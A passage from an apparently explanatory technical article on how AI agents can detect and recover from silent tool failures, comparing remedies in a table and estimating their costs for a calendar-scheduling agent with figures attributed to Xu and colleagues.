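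Training the same model to repair the count was riskier. The trained model also made no errors on the fault it had practised, but it gave wrong answers in 45.3% of runs with the other faults. Developers who train a model on recoveries should therefore test it on new kinds of failure, including some where the correct response is to stop.

### Choosing a remedy

It makes sense to begin with the tool, since a tool that returns an explicit error helps every agent that uses it. A developer who can't change the tool can add a check to the harness, and one who can change neither can still give the agent an instruction. The right check depends on the failure:

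| Silent failure | What to try first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write with no effect | Return the stored record, or check the intended effect | Updates that appear late |
| Command that skips its action | Report that the program is waiting, then check the result | Programs that ask nothing |
| Ignored filter | Reject unknown parameters, then test the count | Filters inside a query string and consistent errors |
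| Empty read | Run a similar query that should return something | Faults that affect only the original query |
| Partial data | Compare the rows received with an independent total | A total with the same fault |
| Stale data | Give the time of each result | Facts that change sooner than expected |

The suggestions for empty, partial and stale reads are based on how those faults work and have less experimental support than the others. Developers should also test any remedy with working tools, because a check that catches every lost write but rejects one in five good writes may create more work than it saves.

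To compare costs, suppose that an agent schedules meetings through a calendar whose interface has changed for a fraction *p* of tasks. Let *c*₀ be the number of model calls per task when nothing has changed, *c*₁ the number after a change, *s* the success rate after a change, and *L* the cost of a lost meeting, measured in model calls. If every task succeeds when nothing has changed, the average cost per task is

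(1 − *p*)*c*₀ + *p*(*c*₁ + (1 − *s*)*L*).

Xu and colleagues provide nearly all the numbers. They didn't measure the read-back instruction with valid experience, so the table assumes that it adds one call to the usual 2.9. It also assumes that 2% of tasks follow a change:

| Remedy | *c*₀ | *c*₁ | *s* | Cost if *L* = 100 | Cost if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 4.0 | 45% | 4.0 | 13.9 |
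| Return the stored record | 2.7 | 4.6 | 79% | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Read the documentation, next to the request | 3.6 | 3.7 | 99% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Read back and correct | 3.9 | 6.5 | 91% | 4.1 | 5.8 |

If losing a meeting is as bad as making 100 calls, returning the stored record is the best option, and telling the agent to read back is slightly worse than using no remedy. If losing a meeting is as bad as making 1,000 calls, every remedy is far better than none, and reading the documentation looks best.

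But that instruction works only if the documentation is complete and the agent's call is wrong, so it doesn't help when a service discards correct calls. The other two remedies could reveal that kind of loss, although the success rates above may not apply, because an agent can't fix a correct call by rewriting it. If they did apply, the read-back instruction would become a better choice than the stored record once preventing a lost meeting was worth more than about 500 calls.
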